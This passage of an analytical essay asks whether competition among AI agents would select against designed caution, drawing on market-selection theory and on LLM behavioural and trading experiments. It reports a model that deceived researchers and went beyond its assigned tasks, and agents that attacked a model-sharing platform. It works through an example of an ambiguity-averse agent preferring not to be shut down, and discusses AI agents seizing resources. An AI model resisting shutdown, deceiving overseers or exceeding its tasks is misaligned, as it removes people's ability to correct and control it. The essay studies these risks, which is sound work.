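After many periods, nearly all the survivors belong to types that choose A about 90 percent of the time, just as Kelly's gambler divides money among outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Each member takes a worse gamble than a rational person would, but the type's members are spread across the different choices.

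Kuhle also applies the argument to fund managers who lose their jobs if returns fall below some minimum. Rational managers all hold the market portfolio, which gives each the best chance of keeping the job, and one severe crash eventually removes them all. Managers who each pick a single asset at random usually do worse, but some happen to hold an asset that escapes the crash.

A group can survive permanently only if it has infinitely many members, which the argument that noise traders survive as a group also assumed. With P at 0.9, a thousand people who each choose A 90 percent of the time would typically last about 20 periods, compared with about 7 for the rational group. A thousand who choose by tossing a coin would be down to about one person after 10 periods. Diversity therefore helps a finite group only if most of its members still make the better choice, or if newcomers replace those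 who are eliminated.

Ambiguity-averse investors could benefit in this way if most others held the same risky assets, because a crash would then eliminate their rivals and spare them. Any group whose assets differed from the majority's could also benefit, including one that took more risk. Ambiguity-averse investors would lose this protection if most investors became cautious in the same way.

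## Would competition among AI agents remove designed caution?

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, often have to act without knowing the odds. A developer could make an agent cautious in such cases, for instance by having it judge each plan by its worst plausible outcome. Some researchers argue that competition wears away safety features, even if most developers want to keep them. Applied to ambiguity aversion, the argument has four steps:

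1. A cautious agent passes up some profitable actions, or pays to make them safer.
2. It therefore earns less, or attracts fewer customers, than an agent that acts on a precise estimate of the odds.
3. Capital, customers and copies go to the agents that do better.
4. After enough rounds, hardly any cautious agents are left.

This is the market selection hypothesis with AI agents in place of traders, so the results about traders can help us judge it.

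### Where the argument comes from

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave an early version of the argument that competition would remove designed caution. He imagines companies giving their agents goals along with "side-constraints", such as never breaking the law. Agents with a weaker constraint, such as not getting caught breaking the law, will generally do better "because they have more options". Companies then copy the successful agents, so weak constraints spread.

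The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the only three conditions natural selection needs: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to firms and governments. They expect AI systems to eventually make faster and better decisions, and companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI. They write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will "eventually be displaced by those who do not".

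Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe several ways selection could act on agents. One is "being discarded and replaced over time by model developers and users" because of how the agents perform after release. They suggest that competitive training could favor traits that evolution may have favored in humans, including aggression, deception and risk-seeking. They also distinguish selection from competition, since agents can compete even when none can adapt.

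These arguments concern moral constraints, human oversight and conflict-prone traits. They don't directly address ambiguity aversion, but it is natural to infer that they extend to it, since an agent that avoids unknown odds also has fewer options.

But extra options help an agent only if it uses them well. A trader who refuses to bet can do better than one who bets on a wrong estimate, as in the earlier example of an overpriced claim on heads. A rule against betting at unknown odds can therefore protect an agent from its own mistakes, though it can also make the agent miss some good opportunities.

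### What plays the part of wealth

The theorems apply most directly to an agent that controls its own capital and reinvests what it earns. Kulveit and colleagues think that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. Today, though, people mostly choose AI agents as products. Developers decide which models to release and buyers decide which ones to use, which is closer to imitation than to investing. The table roughly translates the economic terms for each case. This translation is an inference from the models, not a result in any of them.

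| Market models | Agent that reinvests its earnings | Product that people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Capital under its control | Number of users or running copies |
| Saving | Share of earnings it reinvests | No direct counterpart |
| Truth | Actual odds of the outcomes it bets on | Actual results, as far as buyers and testers can see them |
| Insurance | Hedges, or safer and less profitable investments | Human review, or turning down doubtful tasks |
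| Vanishing | Its share of capital goes to zero | People stop using it and copying its design |

Saving is the hardest part of the model to apply to AI agents. Guerdjikova and Sciubba's ambiguity-averse trader survives because she chooses to save more. When an AI agent invests a company's money, the owners usually decide how much of the profit to keep. If all owners pay out the same fraction, a cautious agent can't make up for poor bets by saving more. This result, the most favorable to cautious agents, therefore probably applies to few of the agents that exist now.

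Hendrycks points out that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and that AI generations could be very short. For agents that reinvest, the speed of selection depends on the number of independent bets. Suppose an agent thinks a fair coin has a 0.55 chance of heads and competes with an agent that knows the truth. If both bet in proportion to their beliefs, the mistaken agent's relative wealth typically halves after about 138 bets. That takes more than 11 years at one bet a month, but about three hours at 1,000 bets a day.

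Faster trading doesn't always speed up selection. An agent that trades shares in one company 1,000 times a day isn't making 1,000 independent bets, because its results still depend mainly on that company. Selection would be fast among agents that handle many unrelated small risks, and slow among agents whose results all depend on the state of the economy.

### When people do the choosing

If people select the agents, the outcome depends on what they measure and for how long. Hammond and colleagues think judging agents by their performance relative to others could favor undesirable traits. A simple example shows how it could favor boldness.

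Suppose a developer tests ten investing agents and copies the most successful one. Five agents hold a safe asset that returns 5 percent per period. The other five are bold, and each makes a separate bet every period that is equally likely to gain or lose 20 percent. After one period, a bold agent leads unless all five bets have failed, so the developer copies a bold agent about 97 percent of the time. If the developer waited 50 periods while the agents reinvested, a bold agent would lead only about 4 percent of the time. Whether copying the winner favors caution can therefore depend on how long the test runs.

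Rare accidents make short records even more misleading. Suppose an agent handles a firm's contracts, and a human review of doubtful cases costs $1,000 a month. Without the review, the agent has a 2 percent chance each month of making an error that costs $100,000. The review is worth paying for because it prevents an average loss of $2,000 a month. But an agent that skips the review would get through about 78 percent of years without an error, and in those years it would have better results. Even if buyers compared five-year records, the agent without the review would look better about 30 percent of the time.

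The example assumes that the firm bears the loss from the error. If a customer or a stranger bears it instead, the agent without the review looks better no matter how long its record is. In the market models, traders bear their own losses, so a reckless trader eventually has nothing left to bet. An AI agent that harms other people may lose nothing unless the law makes its owner pay. This is perhaps the biggest gap in the comparison, and it makes the erosion argument stronger than it would be based on the theorems alone.

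### When caution would be costly

Cautious agents are most likely to lose out to competitors in tasks that are repeated many times, such as bidding for online advertisements, because the odds in such tasks may be stable enough to learn. An agent that always considers the same wide range of probabilities will tend to lose to a rival that learns the odds, like the Bayesian with the right model in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*.

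An ambiguity-averse agent that learns from the data has a better chance of surviving, because its range of probabilities narrows as evidence accumulates and it acts more and more like its rival. In a learnable world, competition would therefore remove caution that ignores evidence, but an agent that was cautious only while it knew little could survive.

Caution helps most when no agent knows the odds, as may happen on new kinds of tasks, where all the agents' models may be wrong. An agent that trusts a precise but wrong estimate can then lose a lot of money. One that distrusts the estimate bets less on it and so loses more slowly, but it still loses to a rival whose models are better.

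The price of insurance matters too. Cautious agents lose little by insuring when their risks are separate, because insurers can spread those risks. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, which could make them fail at the same time and in the same way. Like a drought that hits the whole economy, such failures would cost more than fair odds to insure against, and agents that bought the insurance would hold a steadily shrinking share of wealth.

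The same similarity could also help a cautious minority, because one shared failure could eliminate most of its rivals. Which effect is larger depends on how often such failures occur and how much the insurance costs. Neither the market models nor the work on AI agents gives an estimate.

Cautious agents may also survive if they work for steady fees. In markets where traders can't sell their future income, a trader who always has some income almost never vanishes, whatever their beliefs. An AI agent with a long-term contract might have similar protection, but it would be weaker than a human worker's because a customer can cancel the contract and a developer can withdraw the model.

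### How language models handle unknown odds

The argument assumes that some agents are ambiguity averse and others aren't. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by giving language models the same choices that psychologists give people.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models, including small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, on a version of Ellsberg's urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unknown mixture. A red ball from the chosen urn won a prize, such as $30. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more consistently than people do. A small Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering avoided unknown odds but didn't seem to mind ordinary risk, since it nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff when the odds were known.

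This doesn't prove that the models are ambiguity averse in the economists' sense. Only red balls won, so a model that estimated that the unknown urn held fewer red balls would make the same choice. Ellsberg ruled out this explanation by also asking about bets on black.

The experiment also doesn't show how strong the preference is. Both urns offered the same prize, so even a tiny preference for known odds could lead a model to choose the known urn every time. If the unknown urn also held equal numbers of red and black, the choice would cost nothing on average, and selection would not put models that made it at a disadvantage. To find out whether the preference would hurt a model in competition, researchers would have to measure how much money the model gives up to avoid the unknown urn.

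In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from four companies a wider set of questions, 100 times each. On the six questions about preferences, including one based on Ellsberg's work, newer and larger models more often gave the answers most people give, even where those answers violate expected utility. Claude 2 did so on one question, Claude 3 Haiku on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. On questions about beliefs, newer and larger models tended to be more accurate.

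Guerdjikova and Sciubba also assume that their ambiguity-averse traders have accurate beliefs but preferences that depart from expected utility. The resemblance is loose, because the counts combine ambiguity with attitudes to risk and time. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Bini and colleagues suggest that the human-like answers come partly from training on human feedback. If so, some models may have acquired an aversion to ambiguity that nobody designed.

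Users may be able to weaken designed caution. When Bini and colleagues told the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility, their answers moved modestly in that direction. Tak and colleagues changed models' internal activity to resemble sadness, which made two of the small models more willing to choose the unknown urn. Selection among human traders has to work by replacing them, because their attitudes to ambiguity are hard to change, but a company that thinks its AI agent is too cautious might only have to rewrite the instructions.

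### What happens when language models share a market

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade an asset in a type of market where human traders often create price bubbles. The models kept the price near its fundamental value, and their strategies varied less than people's do. If AI agents are that similar, market selection has few differences to act on, at least until developers design agents that differ more.

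In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found more variety among 15 models. In each market, six agents forecast the price of a risky asset for 50 periods, and their average forecast largely determined the price. The asset paid an average of 3 per period and the interest rate was 5 percent, so the asset's fundamental value was 3/0.05 = 60. Agents earned up to 1,300 points per period for accurate forecasts and nothing if they were off by more than 7.

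When all six agents used the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles in at least some runs. GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini kept the price at or very close to 60. Saxena and colleagues then combined six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. The price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in about half of the 50 runs.

They also put a single GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash agent into a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, which tend to create bubbles. Each new agent began by forecasting 60, then started following the trend when that forecast earned it little. GPT-5 Mini changed gradually, mixing fundamental value with the trend, and made price swings smaller. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and made the swings larger.

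| Newcomer | Newcomer's average earnings | Qwen agents' average earnings | Effect on price swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | Smaller |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | Larger |

In the experiment, every agent's forecast always counted for one sixth of the average, however much the agent had earned, so there was no selection. We can calculate the effect of imitation by assuming that the agents' shares follow the replicator dynamics, with these earnings as payoffs. After one round, GPT-5 Mini's share would fall from 16.7 to 13.6 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's would rise to 21.6 percent, so selection would favor the agent that made the market less stable.

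The erosion argument predicts this kind of result, although GPT-5 Mini's moderation isn't the same as ambiguity aversion. The payoffs would also change as the mix of agents changed. Gemini 3 Flash did well by predicting what trend-following agents would do, and it might do worse in a market full of agents like itself.

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes that did include selection. Language models played a game in which each could gain by not cooperating, and later generations could inherit the most successful strategies. Under the same selection process, groups of Claude agents continued to cooperate about 80 to 90 percent of the time, while GPT-4 agents started at about 70 percent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 percent. The experiment tested cooperation rather than caution, but the same design could be used to test whether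 agents that avoid unknown odds die out.

### Developers can select for safety

A developer doesn't have to release the agent that would earn the most. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had fallen short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But in internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

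The most capable agent doesn't always spread, because a developer's tests are part of the selection process. But a model failed these tests for deception and for exceeding its instructions, so we can't tell from this whether developers would favor an agent that avoids unknown odds.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, raises the related objection that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. OpenAI interrupted its own progress to some extent. TechSpot reports that the company slowed its development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also decided to slow the release of its new Astra model because of the model's "critical" cybersecurity capabilities.

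But competition can also affect the developers' standards. In an update to its safety framework, OpenAI said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The clause may no longer apply. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI has since replaced many of its controls and considers its original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

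A developer that accepts delays may lose customers to a faster rival unless all developers accept the same delays. OpenAI says it will advocate international standards for deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Hendrycks thinks coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that drives selection. The erosion argument is therefore a prediction about what happens without such coordination.

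### Avoiding unknown odds is different from being safe

People who worry about competition among AI agents mostly want agents to defer to humans and accept being shut down. Ambiguity aversion doesn't guarantee either, and it can even make an agent resist.

Suppose an agent values finishing its current task at 10. Being stopped is worth 18 to the agent if people then give it a better task, and 4 if they don't. The agent thinks the chance of a better task is between 0.2 and 0.8. An expected-utility agent that puts the chance at one half values being stopped at 11, so it lets people stop it. A maxmin agent uses the lowest chance, 0.2, and values being stopped at 6.8, so it would rather continue. If the unknown odds applied to continuing instead, the maxmin rule would favor stopping.

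The survival theorems are about which bets or saving habits make traders rich, and none of them covers an agent's willingness to accept shutdown. Traders in the market models lose influence only by losing their share of wealth, and nobody can switch them off. Hendrycks compares an agent that is easy to deactivate with one that a company has built into its daily operations. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so the second is more likely to spread, even if both earn the same. But buyers may prefer an agent they can easily switch off because it is safer, and that agent would then spread.

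Even where the theorems favor ambiguity-averse traders, their success is a concern because they win by saving more than their rivals until they own nearly everything. An AI agent that succeeded this way would avoid unknown odds but also control most of the capital. Hendrycks lists the pursuit of resources and influence among the harmful traits that could help AI agents spread. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. An ambiguity-averse agent is cautious about its own payoffs. Unless its developers make those payoffs depend on what happens to people, its caution does not protect them.
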